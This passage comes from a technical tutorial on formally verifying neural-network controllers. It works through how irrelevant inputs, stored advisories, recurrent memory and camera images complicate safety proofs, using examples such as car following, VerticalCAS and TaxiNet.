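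Once the command is in the cone of influence, so are all the network's inputs and every variable used to update them. Suppose the car computes the distance travelled, p, from the number of wheel turns and the circumference of its tyres, and corrects the circumference for tyre temperature. Under the hand-written controller, none of this affects the gap to the car in front. If a network receives p, the wheel turns, circumference and temperature enter the cone, along with any inputs to the temperature model.

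Some variables can still be left out of the proof. For example, the update for a record of fuel used depends on the command, but neither the network nor any equation in the cone uses the record, so the prover can delete it as before. The record would have to stay if the network received it as an input, or if the plant model let the car's mass change as the tank empties.

### A weight of −0.001

The designer of the earlier two-neuron network set the weights on p to zero. Suppose training sets them instead and leaves a small remainder:

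h₁ = ReLU(−0.5d − v − 0.001p + 10)

h₂ = ReLU(0.5d + v + 0.001p − 10)

u = h₁ − h₂ = −0.5(d − 20) − v − 0.001p

A negative u accelerates the car, so the farther the car has driven, the more it accelerates to close the gap. The new term stays below 0.1 m/s² over the first 100 m.

After the first few seconds the car's speed hardly changes, so u is close to zero. Setting u = 0 gives d = 20 − 2v − 0.002p, so each metre travelled shortens the gap by 2 mm. At 20 m/s the gap shrinks by 4 cm per second, so v is about −0.04 and the gap is about 20.08 − 0.002p.

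| Distance travelled (m) | Time (s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 19.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 18.1 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 499 | 0.1 |
| 10,040 | 501 | 0 |

The cars collide after about 5,000 cycles. A simulation of a few dozen cycles, which was long enough to test the hand-written controller, shows nothing unusual. A prover that dropped p would analyse the old loop in d and v and wrongly report that the cars never collide. If training had left +0.001 instead, the gap would grow by 2 mm per metre, and the same result would be correct only by luck.

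Here p is entangled state, which means that the task does not need it but the learned controller's commands depend on it. The car can keep its distance without using p, which is how far it has driven, but the proof has to account for p because it affects the network's output.

### Freeing the distance

Tracking p exactly multiplies the number of states by 65,536 again. The alternative is to free p, letting it take any value from 0 to 1,000 m. The term −0.001p then becomes a disturbance w between −1 and 0 m/s².

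How much of the gap can such a disturbance consume? The loop is linear, so the gap is the sum of two parts: the gap without any disturbance, and the accumulated effect of all past values of w. The second part is easiest to calculate in continuous time. If e is the change in the gap caused by w, then

e″ + e′ + 0.5e = w

and a brief push of unit strength changes the gap t seconds later by

h(t) = 2e^(−t/2) sin(t/2)

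(the e on the right is the base of natural logarithms). This response is positive for the first 2π seconds, about 6.3 s, then negative for equally long, and so on, fading quickly. The worst disturbance applies −1 in those cycles whose effect at the critical moment is to shrink the gap, and 0 in the others. The total loss is the area under the positive parts of h:

2 / (1 − e^(−π)) ≈ 2.09 m

Holding the disturbance w at −1 throughout would cause a loss of 2 m, so clever timing adds only 9 cm. In the actual loop, with its 0.1 s cycles, the loss is 2.11 m. If w could also be positive, up to +1, the loss could be about 2.2 m.

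The gap never falls below 9.6 m without the disturbance and stays above 7.4 m with it. This proves that the cars do not collide while p is at most 1,000 m, which covers the first 50 seconds at 20 m/s.

The possible loss grows in proportion to the range allowed for p. For p up to 5,000 m it is 10.5 m, more than the 9.6 m available, so this calculation no longer proves safety, even though the real gap at that distance is still 10 m. Adding the two worst cases is pessimistic because the gap is smallest half a second after the start, while the disturbance takes about six seconds to have its full effect. A prover that follows d and v through time could extend the range to about 9 km. No sound method can prove safety beyond 10,040 m, because the cars do collide there.

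The engineer can also change the system so that the range holds. If the car resets its distance counter to zero every kilometre, p never leaves the range. The same proof then covers a drive of any length, because the freed model already allows p to jump from 1,000 to 0.

### Comparing two copies of the network

The bound on w came from reading the weight −0.001 in a formula. In a network with hundreds of neurons, it is hard to tell from individual weights how much an input affects the output. Suppose the car's network had two more neurons, h₃ = ReLU(0.3p + 5) and h₄ = ReLU(0.3p + 1), and added h₃ − h₄ − 4 to its command. Their weights on p are 300 times as large as 0.001, but the added term is exactly zero for every p ≥ 0.

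A better test compares outputs. The engineer gives a solver two copies of the network with the same d and v but with separate distances p and q, and asks for the largest possible value of

|N(d, v, p) − N(d, v, q)|

over the stated ranges. If the answer is zero, the command does not depend on the distance within those ranges, and p can leave the cone unless something else in it reads p. If the answer is some positive number ε, the engineer can replace N(d, v, p) in the model by N(d, v, 0) + w, with w anywhere between −ε and ε. As with the correction from the road map, the new model contains every real run. For the two-neuron network and distances up to 1,000 m, ε is 1 m/s².

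Self-composition means putting a program next to a copy of itself. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses it to check the fairness of classifiers. A fair network must not change its decision when a person's age or gender changes and the other inputs stay about the same. The question about the car is the same, with distance in place of gender.

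Classifiers add a difficulty because even a slight influence changes the decision near the border between two classes. Athavale and colleagues therefore require the two copies to agree only if the network is confident about at least one of the inputs. A car that chooses between "brake", "hold" and "accelerate" has the same kind of borders, but its safety proof cannot use this exemption because the car also acts on low-confidence decisions.

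With several suspect inputs, the engineer can test them one at a time. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a set of inputs as globally sufficient if fixing those inputs always determines the output, whatever values the others take. They prove that only one such set is minimal when the inputs are yes-or-no, so the order of the tests does not matter. This relies on every combination of input values being possible. Suppose a network receives the distance travelled from both the wheels and a satellite receiver, and the solver considers only states in which the two readings agree. No two such states differ in one reading alone, so each reading passes the test for being left out, even though dropping both would be wrong.

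### Bounding the difference

An upper bound on the answer to the two-copy query is often good enough. The simplest way to compute one is to track the differences between the copies layer by layer. If the sums entering a neuron differ by Δ, its outputs differ by between 0 and Δ, because ReLU passes on all, part or none of a change.

For the two-neuron network and distances up to 1,000 m, the sums entering h₁ and h₂ each differ by at most 1, so each output differs by at most 1 and the command u = h₁ − h₂ by at most 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never active together. Using the bound of 2 doubles the possible loss of gap to between 4 and 5 m, but a proof is still possible here.

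The proof has to track the differences between the two copies of the network from the inputs onward. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) demonstrate this in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* on a network with two inputs, each of which may differ by 0.1 between the copies. Approximating each copy separately and comparing only the results gave a range of output differences 10.9 times as wide as the true range. Linking every neuron to its counterpart in the other copy reduced this to 1.38 times.

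If the bound is still too loose, the solver can divide the problem into cases. Most tools pick a neuron and treat its active and inactive cases separately. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead split on which copy of the network has the larger sum at a neuron. They tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The test had 230 questions about how far the output can move when the inputs change slightly. Tracking differences without splitting answered 42 of them. Splitting on the differences answered 67 more, whereas splitting on individual neurons added at most 12. More than half of the questions were still open after the seven-minute limit for each, although the networks have only about 300 neurons.

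In those questions, every input can change. A question in which only p can change should be easier. In another experiment, Fukuda and colleagues answered 24 of 45 problems when all inputs could change and 41 when only an eighth could. The improvement may be smaller for a controller, because d and v still range over all their values, even though they are equal in both copies.

### How hard the exact answer is

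Exact solvers become impractical at much smaller network sizes. Wang and colleagues ran two of them on small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. With 16 hidden neurons, the SMT-based solver Reluplex took eight hours and a mixed-integer optimiser took less than a second. With 32 neurons, the optimiser took 74 seconds and Reluplex did not finish within a day. With 64 neurons, neither finished within a day. The approximate method took 50 seconds with 64 neurons, and on the smaller networks its bounds were 13 to 40 per cent too high.

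A theoretical reason for this growth is that finding an input in a given range that produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, but every known method for finding one, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The usual proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input for each logical variable. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is hard even for a single layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to one hidden layer with a single output. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), randomly changing the weights does not remove the difficulty.

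Testing whether a network's output is independent of an input is at least as hard as testing whether a network's output is ever positive. Any network f can be extended with an input p ≥ 0 and a final neuron that computes ReLU(f(x) − p). If f is never positive, the new network always returns zero and does not depend on p. If f is positive for some x, the output for that x falls as p rises. A fast test for independence would therefore also show whether f is ever positive.

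The difficulty of verification depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons, at least for shallow networks. Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use the fact that each neuron in a single hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the input space. These boundaries divide the space into regions where the network is linear, so ordinary linear optimisation can check the property in each region. With three inputs, 50 neurons create at most 20,876 regions, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons.

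Two copies of this network have 100 neurons in total. If they shared no inputs, they would have six inputs and up to 1.3 billion regions. Because they share d and v, they have only four inputs and at most 4.1 million regions. Fixing q at zero in one copy leaves three inputs and at most 166,751 regions. This still detects any dependence on q, because a command that always equals the command at q = 0 does not depend on q.

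For a fixed number of inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for one hidden layer. Most theorists expect the exponent to keep growing for any algorithm that solves a W[1]-hard problem, so this result is strong evidence that no verification algorithm can avoid the growth. If the number of layers is not limited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

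### Small effects over many cycles

A bound on the command in one cycle does not by itself bound the effect on the gap. The term −0.001p changes by only 0.002 m/s² from one cycle to the next, but p keeps growing, so the changes accumulate in the same direction and the car crashes.

A disturbance can cause a collision even if it always stays small. For example, if a controller only matches the lead car's speed, u = −v, and a stray input adds −0.01 m/s² to the command, the follower settles at a speed 0.01 m/s higher than the lead car's, where v = −0.01 and the command is zero. It then closes a 20 m gap in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The original controller prevents this with the term −0.5(d − 20), which pushes the gap back towards 20 m, so a disturbance of at most 1 m/s² can never shrink the gap by more than about 2.2 m. The factor relating the disturbance to the lost gap has to come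 from an analysis of the closed loop, because the two-copy query cannot supply it.

Wang and colleagues carry out both steps for a simulated car that estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. They analyse the loop and find that the car stays safe if the estimate is off by at most 0.14 (safe distances in this small-scale simulation run from 0.5 to 1.9). They then use their two-copy bound to show that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's ordinary error adds 0.0730, for a total of 0.1298, which is within the limit.

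The figure of 0.0730 is the weak point, because it is the largest error on a set of recorded images and a new image could produce a larger one. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with deliberately altered images, the total error never exceeded 0.14. With pixel changes of up to 10/255, five times the certified amount, about 17 per cent of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### Which inputs mattered in one run

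A network's output may depend on p in some situations but not in others. Suppose the car can only brake or accelerate, and brakes when −0.5(d − 20) − v − 0.001p is positive. At equal speeds and a gap of 30 m, it accelerates however far it has travelled. At equal speeds and a gap of 19.5 m, it brakes if it has travelled less than 250 m and accelerates otherwise.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by defining an explanation of a decision as a set of inputs that, if held at their observed values, guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. At 30 m, the gap and the relative speed together explain the decision to accelerate. At 19.5 m, an explanation of the decision to brake must include p if p can exceed 250 m.

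An explanation for a run of several cycles is a set of inputs from each cycle whose values together force the whole sequence of decisions. The free inputs must still obey the plant's equations, so fixing a value in one cycle can also fix it in later ones. For example, if a robot's target does not move, its position in the first cycle determines its position in the eighth.

An explanation of k cycles can be checked by giving the solver k linked copies of the network, but this quickly takes too much computation. The paper's incremental method instead starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one by one, beginning with the first cycle. By the time it reaches a later cycle, the inputs still fixed have already forced the earlier decisions, so each query needs only one copy of the network. No input can be removed from the resulting explanation, though a different explanation might be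 smaller.

Another method looks for the smallest explanation. It collects sets of inputs whose change could alter a decision, then searches for the smallest selection that includes at least one input from every such set.

The main experiment used small networks that steer a robot across a 10 × 10 grid. Each network has two layers of eight neurons and receives eight inputs per cycle. The table summarises the results for 931 runs of up to 14 cycles. Sizes and times are averages over the runs each method completed.

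| Method | Inputs in the explanation | Time (s) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cycle separately | 34 | 1 | 99.9% |
| All cycles in one query | 33 | 304 | 98% |
| Incremental | 18 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Smallest explanation | 7 | 39 | 99.7% |

In one run of eight cycles, five of the 64 input values were enough to force every move. These were some of the robot's position readings at the start and one sensor reading in the sixth cycle. On a second task, where the network had 32 neurons per layer, finding the smallest explanation took 267 seconds on average, and the explanations contained five inputs. Bassan and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate the importance of inputs without a proof. The sets of inputs these methods selected often failed to force the decisions, and did so more often in longer runs.

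An explanation shows that the other inputs could have varied in that run without changing the decision. The prover still cannot drop them from the model, because the decision in the next run may depend on them. But if changing p alone alters even one decision, the network depends on p, and the engineer can skip the two-copy query.

### How training creates the dependence

Training may leave a weight on p because the weight barely increases the training error. Suppose a network learns to imitate a human driver from recordings of 100 m drives. Over that distance, the term −0.001p adds about 0.003 to the mean squared error. If the driver's own commands vary by around 0.5 m/s² in similar situations, that variation adds about 0.25, which makes the effect of p hard to detect. The recordings also contain no drive long enough to show the damage the term does over longer distances.

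Sometimes the dependence reduces the training error. Suppose every recorded trip ends in city traffic, where the driver follows more closely. The traffic causes the change, but if the network receives no information about traffic, the distance travelled helps it predict the driver's commands, so training gives p a negative weight.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this effect. In their introductory example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded commands well, since a driver who is braking usually continues to brake for a moment. On the road the network has to start braking itself, and with the light off it does not. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard learns to watch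 for pedestrians.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained pairs of networks on several standard control tasks and computer games. One network in each pair also received the previous action, which the task does not require. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. When the networks controlled the task themselves, the one with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In the game Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other network but played worse.

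De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in published driving-simulator results for two networks, identical except that one also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

An engineer who chose between these networks by their error on recorded data would pick the one that drives worse. In the control tasks and games, the researchers added the misleading input on purpose, so the results do not show how common the problem is in controllers already in use. The driving result is closer to practice, because past positions are a natural input for a driving network.

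Later work found the effect in other settings. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) added irrelevant inputs to simulated control tasks, and all the standard imitation methods it tested failed. A method that plans ahead before each action was much more robust. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which networks that learned a reward from human preferences relied on the wrong features, even after people had compared large numbers of examples. A controller trained to maximise such a reward can inherit the error.

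Some remedies make the learned behaviour less sensitive to irrelevant inputs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) trains a second network to recover the misleading information from the controller's internal values, and trains the controller to prevent this. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), simulated robot arms learned a task while six irrelevant cubes stayed in the same places. A method designed to ignore such objects succeeded in 82 to 96 per cent of trials under changed conditions. Such results are not enough for a safety proof, because a network that is nearly insensitive to p can still have a weight of −0.001 on it.

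The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose can remove the dependence completely. During training, they multiply each input by 0 or 1 at random and give the network this selection as an additional input, so one network learns to act on every possible selection. They then run the system under different selections and keep the one with the highest reward. In two of the control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the inputs that mattered. Once the selection is fixed, the network multiplies every rejected input p by exactly zero, so a tool that simplifies 0·p to 0 can remove p from the cone, as it did for the hand-written controller.

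## Stored commands, network memory and camera images

An engineer can mask out an input that the task does not need. Other state is in the loop because of how the controller is designed, and masking it would produce a different controller. For example, a collision warning may depend on the previous warning, a recurrent network carries its hidden state from one cycle to the next, and a camera image changes with the height of the sun.

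### The previous advisory in VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a benchmark derived from ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Once a second it advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, how to climb or descend to avoid another, the intruder. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the encounter by the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, h, in feet; the ownship's climb rate, c, in feet per second; and the time τ, in seconds, until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a, one cycle gives

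h' = h − c − 0.5a

c' = c + a

τ' = τ − 1

The fourth state variable is the advisory from the previous cycle, which has nine possible values: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and four that strengthen a climb or descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500. The competition report gives these rates in feet per second, apparently by mistake, since 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound. The controller has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The network for the stored advisory computes a score for each of the nine advisories from h, c and τ. The advisory with the highest score goes to the pilot and into memory for the next cycle.

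The model needs the stored advisory to determine which network to use. Fixing the advisory at "clear of conflict" would run the same network in every cycle, but the real system switches to another network as soon as it advises a climb. The pilot model also depends on the stored advisory, because the pilot stops accelerating when the new advisory repeats the old one and the aircraft already complies with it. Letting the stored advisory take any value would be sound, but the model could then use any of the nine networks in any cycle, which might lead to spurious violations.

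Tracking the advisory takes comparatively little computation. The advisory has only nine possible values, and when a prover follows a small set of aircraft states, they often all lead to the same one. CROWN-Reach, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, checks this in every cycle. If a set led to two advisories, a prover could split it and follow each part with its own network.

In the benchmark, the intruder starts between 129 and 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The time τ starts at 25 s, and the stored advisory starts as "clear of conflict". The tools must show that the aircraft stay more than 100 ft apart vertically after each of the first ten cycles, for each of four initial climb rates. The pilot may choose among up to three accelerations per cycle, but the rules let tools assume the pilot always chooses the middle value, or always the one that brings the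 aircraft closest together.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Least favourable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| −25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| −28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

CORA and CROWN-Reach solved all eight cases and agreed on every one. JuliaReach tried only the four cases with the middle acceleration and reached the same verdicts. No case took longer than 0.4 s. The stored advisory still caused extra work, because CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for a controller that switches between networks, so their developers wrote special programs for this benchmark.

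The verdict at −22.5 ft/s depends on the pilot's acceleration. If the system starts from h = −129 and advises a climb in each of the first three cycles, the pilot may accelerate at a quarter of gravity (8.05 ft/s²), at the middle value of 9.39 ft/s², or at a third of gravity.

| Cycle | h at 8.05 ft/s² | h at 9.39 ft/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129.0 | −129.0 |
| 1 | −110.5 | −111.2 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −102.8 |
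| 3 | −97.7 | −103.8 |

With the gentler pull, the aircraft enters the forbidden zone by about two feet. This violation also refutes the original requirement, which covers every choice the pilot may make. The safe verdicts do not prove that requirement, even at −19.5 ft/s, because a pilot who varies the acceleration can produce up to 3¹⁰ (59,049) different sequences in ten cycles, and each may lead the networks to different advice.

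The unsafe verdicts are also less alarming than they seem, because a near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 ft of each other vertically and 500 ft horizontally. In cycle 3, they are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

### The memory of a recurrent network

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it uses and updates in every cycle. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) models such a controller as a function that takes an observation and the current hidden state and returns a command and the next hidden state. A run of the loop consists of the plant's state and the network's hidden state in each cycle, although the properties proved in the paper refer only to the plant. The proof also needs a set of initial hidden states, and it does not cover a controller that restarts with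 a hidden state outside that set.

Memory is useful when the sensors miss something. Suppose the car that follows another can measure the gap d but not the relative speed v. One memory unit m is enough to replace the missing measurement:

u = −0.5(d − 20) − 10(d − m)

m' = d

The unit stores the previous gap. The gap changes by 0.1v per cycle, so 10(d − m) is the relative speed one cycle ago, and the car behaves almost as before.

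Freeing m does not work here. If d and m can each be anywhere between 10 and 30 m, the last term can be anything from −200 to 200 m/s², and the model contains collisions. In real runs m stays within half a metre of d, which keeps the term between −5 and 5 m/s². The proof depends on this relation between memory and plant, which a range for m alone does not express.

In this example an engineer can see what m stores. Training need not produce anything so tidy. Suppose the network also receives the distance travelled, p, and has two memory units:

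m₁' = d + p

m₂' = p

u = −0.5(d − 20) − 10(d − m₁ + m₂)

The difference m₁ − m₂ is the previous gap, so the commands are the same as with one unit. Neither d nor p is negative before a collision, so ReLU neurons can store both sums unchanged. Unit m₂ contains only the distance travelled, which is irrelevant to keeping a safe gap, so an engineer who discovered this might drop it. With m₂ fixed at zero, the model's car would brake at about 1,000 m/s² after the first 100 m.

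Countless other mixtures of d and p would give the same commands and therefore the same training error. Training may not produce the one in which each unit stands for a single quantity, so a unit's meaning, even if we can identify it, does not justify dropping the unit. In this linear example, the method of collecting weighted sums, which found the gap between the two cars from their positions, also finds the right reduction, which keeps d, v and m₁ − m₂. In a ReLU network, this calculation is valid only while the same neurons stay active.

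A prover can handle memory over a fixed number of cycles by unrolling the network. It makes one copy of the network for each cycle and connects each copy's memory outputs to the next copy's memory inputs. The result is an ordinary feedforward network whose inputs are the initial memory and all the observations so far. A recurrent network with 50 neurons, unrolled over the 100 cycles of a ten-second drive, becomes a network with 5,000 neurons, and the exact solvers in the previous section already failed on two copies of a 64-neuron network.

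A controller without memory allows a method that takes less computation. After each cycle, the prover can enclose the reachable values of d and v in a simple shape, such as a box, and start again with a single copy of the network. With 50 memory units, the box has 52 dimensions instead of two. It also loses the information that m stays close to d, so the bounds on the command quickly become useless.

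Hosseini and colleagues combine a fast approximate method with a slow exact one. The approximate method carries bounds on the plant and the memory from one cycle to the next. The exact method encodes all the cycles in a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is active. The bounds often show that a neuron must be active, or must be inactive, in a given cycle, so the solver can omit its variable for that cycle. On simulated tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two public reinforcement learning libraries, their combined method was faster than the best earlier method in every case, by up to a factor of ten. Their definitions also cover newer kinds of memory, such as LSTMs and state-space models, but the experiments used plain recurrent networks.

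### What a camera adds to the state

A camera image depends on the sun, the weather, the paint on the road and the background as well as on the plant. If ξ stands for all of these and C(s, ξ) is the image taken in state s, the loop becomes

s' = f(s, N(C(s, ξ)), w)

The plant's equations f do not contain ξ. For example, a car on a dry road brakes equally well at noon and at dusk. But if the network's command changes with the light, the height of the sun is entangled state, as the distance travelled was.

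Lighting also persists from one cycle to the next. Suppose the car estimates the gap from an image and, in low sun, overestimates it by 20 m. When the controller has closed the estimated gap to 20 m, the true gap is zero. If the error instead alternated between +20 and −20 m from cycle to cycle, the effects would nearly cancel, and the gap would change by less than half a metre. A model can therefore give the wrong verdict if it has the right error sizes but ignores how long the errors last.

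Nobody can write down all of ξ. An engineer can leave it out by assuming an ideal scene, let a small part of it vary within a range, or divide it into a few conditions and measure how the network performs in each.

### A runway drawn by geometry

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) verifies a network that uses camera images to land an aircraft. The scene contains only the two edges of a runway, seen through an ideal pinhole camera. Each pixel in the 16 × 16 image is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise.

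Santa Cruz and Shoukry turn this camera into a ReLU network with hand-set weights, so that an existing network verifier can analyse the camera and the controller together. To account for perspective, the camera model divides by a point's distance when it computes where the point appears in the image, and a ReLU network cannot divide exactly. They therefore replace the aircraft's position and pitch with the image coordinates of the ends of the runway's edges. This moves the division into the plant's equations, which the network verifier does not have to handle. The camera network then only has to determine whether a line crosses the sides of a given pixel, which ReLU neurons can do by comparing the signs of a few sums.

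The camera network uses 68 neurons per pixel for each edge of the runway, or 34,816 for the whole image, while the controller has only 256. In the ideal scene, the camera network produces exactly the same image as the pinhole formulas for every position of the aircraft.

The proof first determines how much the command may vary. It divides the new coordinates into 4,096 small cubes, computes the command at the centre of each, and assumes that commands elsewhere in the cube differ from it by at most μ. A model checker then looks for a path from cube to cube that reaches an unsafe region within 20 cycles. It found none for values of μ up to 1.1 radians per second, and each of these searches took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds. The network verifier must then show that the real commands stay within this limit in every cube. The paper plots the times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, gives an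 average of 76 seconds per cube, and reports that the controller is safe. At that rate, checking all 4,096 cubes takes about three and a half days.

In place of ξ, the proof assumes that only the two lines affect the image. The guarantee therefore does not cover fog, glare, worn markings, image noise or another aircraft on the runway. It also does not apply directly to a network that receives photographs, because the camera model produces only line drawings. A program that extracts the runway's edges from photographs could supply such drawings, but it would need its own proof. The property is also limited to avoiding one unsafe region for 20 cycles, or two seconds, of flight at constant speed, with the aircraft's course already pointing towards the runway.

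### A learned stand-in for the camera

Roads are harder to describe by geometry, so researchers train a separate network to produce the images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, do this for a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, one network in the car estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 × 32 colour image, and another sets how hard the car brakes.

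Earlier stand-ins were generative adversarial networks, which vary their images using random input numbers. Those numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which conditions a proof over a range of them covers. Akinwande and colleagues instead use one physical quantity, the sun's altitude, between 0° and 90°. They recorded 240 simulated drives (13,056 frames) and used 150 of the drives to train their network, which they call a world model and which has about 29,000 parameters. It scored 0.82 on new frames on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. An earlier generator with about 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49.

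In the proof, the sun's altitude may take any value in its range in every cycle. It hardly changes during a real braking manoeuvre, and the model still includes the runs in which the light stays the same throughout.

The researchers divided the starting states (distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. The analysis took 550 hours of computation on graphics processors and gave the following results.

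| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| The car always stops in time | 4,677 |
| A collision is possible | 3,498 |
| Undecided after analysis | 3 |
| Not yet analysed | 1,822 |

Most of the collisions would happen with any controller. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so at 30 m/s it needs about 57 m to stop. In nearly a third of the starting states, the obstacle is already too close for the car to stop in time.

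Akinwande and colleagues also completed the proof for an older greyscale version of the task, using a generator from earlier work. The best previous method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The new procedure decided every cell in 1,043 hours, so a complete answer is possible even with a learned camera. They estimate the colour version would take about 3,600 hours in total.

The guarantee rests on the unproven assumption that, for every state, the real image is one that the world model produces for some altitude of the sun. The typical pixel error on new simulated frames is 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 15 times the pixel change of 2/255 that Wang and colleagues certified for their simulated car. The model does not cover rain, night or other roads, and the researchers have not trained it on images from a real camera.

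The proof also covers a different distance estimator from the one in the original colour benchmark. The original estimator uses attention, a mechanism that current verifiers can bound only loosely. In a ten-hour trial, the procedure verified 10 cells with an attention network of the original size and 120 with a smaller convolutional network. The main experiment therefore used the convolutional network, although its average error was 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the large attention network.

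### Error rates for each lighting condition

For very large perception networks, an engineer can replace both the camera and the network in the proof with a table of their errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images.

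The model has 15 states, one for each combination of five ranges of sideways position and three of heading, plus an error state for an aircraft more than 8 m off the centreline or more than 35° off course. The network's outputs on a set of recorded images show how often it produces each possible estimate in each state. These frequencies replace the camera and the network in the model. Together with the controller and the aircraft's movement, they determine the probability of moving from any state to any other in one cycle.

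The frequencies depend strongly on the light. TaxiNet estimated the heading range correctly in 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones. When the aircraft was in the middle of the taxiway and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet's estimate from the dark images was correct 499 times, and 621 times it had the right position but a heading to one side. Watson and colleagues therefore make a separate table for each lighting condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of cycles, here 20.

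The next table gives the highest probability of reaching the error state within two scenarios, if the aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90 per cent probability.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random in every cycle | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all images, which is equivalent to redrawing the lighting at random in every cycle. This makes bright taxiways look ten times as dangerous as they are and dark ones little more than half as dangerous as they are. Averaging over a variable hides the possibility that it stays at its worst value throughout the run, whereas freeing the variable allows for it.

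The calculation is fast because its running time does not depend on the size of the network. Preparing the summaries for both lighting conditions took 80 seconds on a laptop, and combining them for a new sequence takes a fraction of a second. If the order of bright and dark scenarios is unknown, a general rule still bounds the probability of error in k scenarios at 1 − 0.694ᵏ, for suitable starting conditions. For five scenarios the bound is 84 per cent, which is too high to support a safety claim for this aircraft.

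The same method can describe other changes in the surroundings. In a model of a small racing car with a laser scanner, each scenario is a piece of track. From a similar starting condition, the probability of an error was zero over four straight pieces, and at most 7 per cent over four right turns and 34 per cent over four left turns. An engineer could use this result to decide which turns need more training data, or could keep the car on clockwise tracks until the left turns improve.

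These figures rest on the assumption that the lighting condition and the current state together fix the probabilities of the network's estimates. The calculation therefore treats each cycle's estimate as an independent draw, even though a puddle or a shadow can cause errors in many consecutive images. Suppose the network is wrong in one image out of ten, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five wrong estimates in a row. The probability that five given consecutive estimates are all wrong is 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but can be as high as 1 in 10 if one puddle causes them all. The calculation also treats frequencies from a limited set of images as exact, and all positions within a range as equivalent. Watson and colleagues advise caution with the computed probabilities and suggest using them mainly to find trends.

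## Controllers made smaller or sparser so that reduction works

An engineer who can still change the network can make the proof easier in two ways. Using fewer neurons makes each solver query faster, and using fewer inputs lets the prover drop state variables. Neither change guarantees the other. The two-neuron network with a weight of −0.001 on the distance travelled, p, is small, but its proof still has to account for p. A 300-neuron network that receives only the gap d and the relative speed v takes far longer to analyse, but the prover can delete p immediately.

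### Merging neurons that always agree

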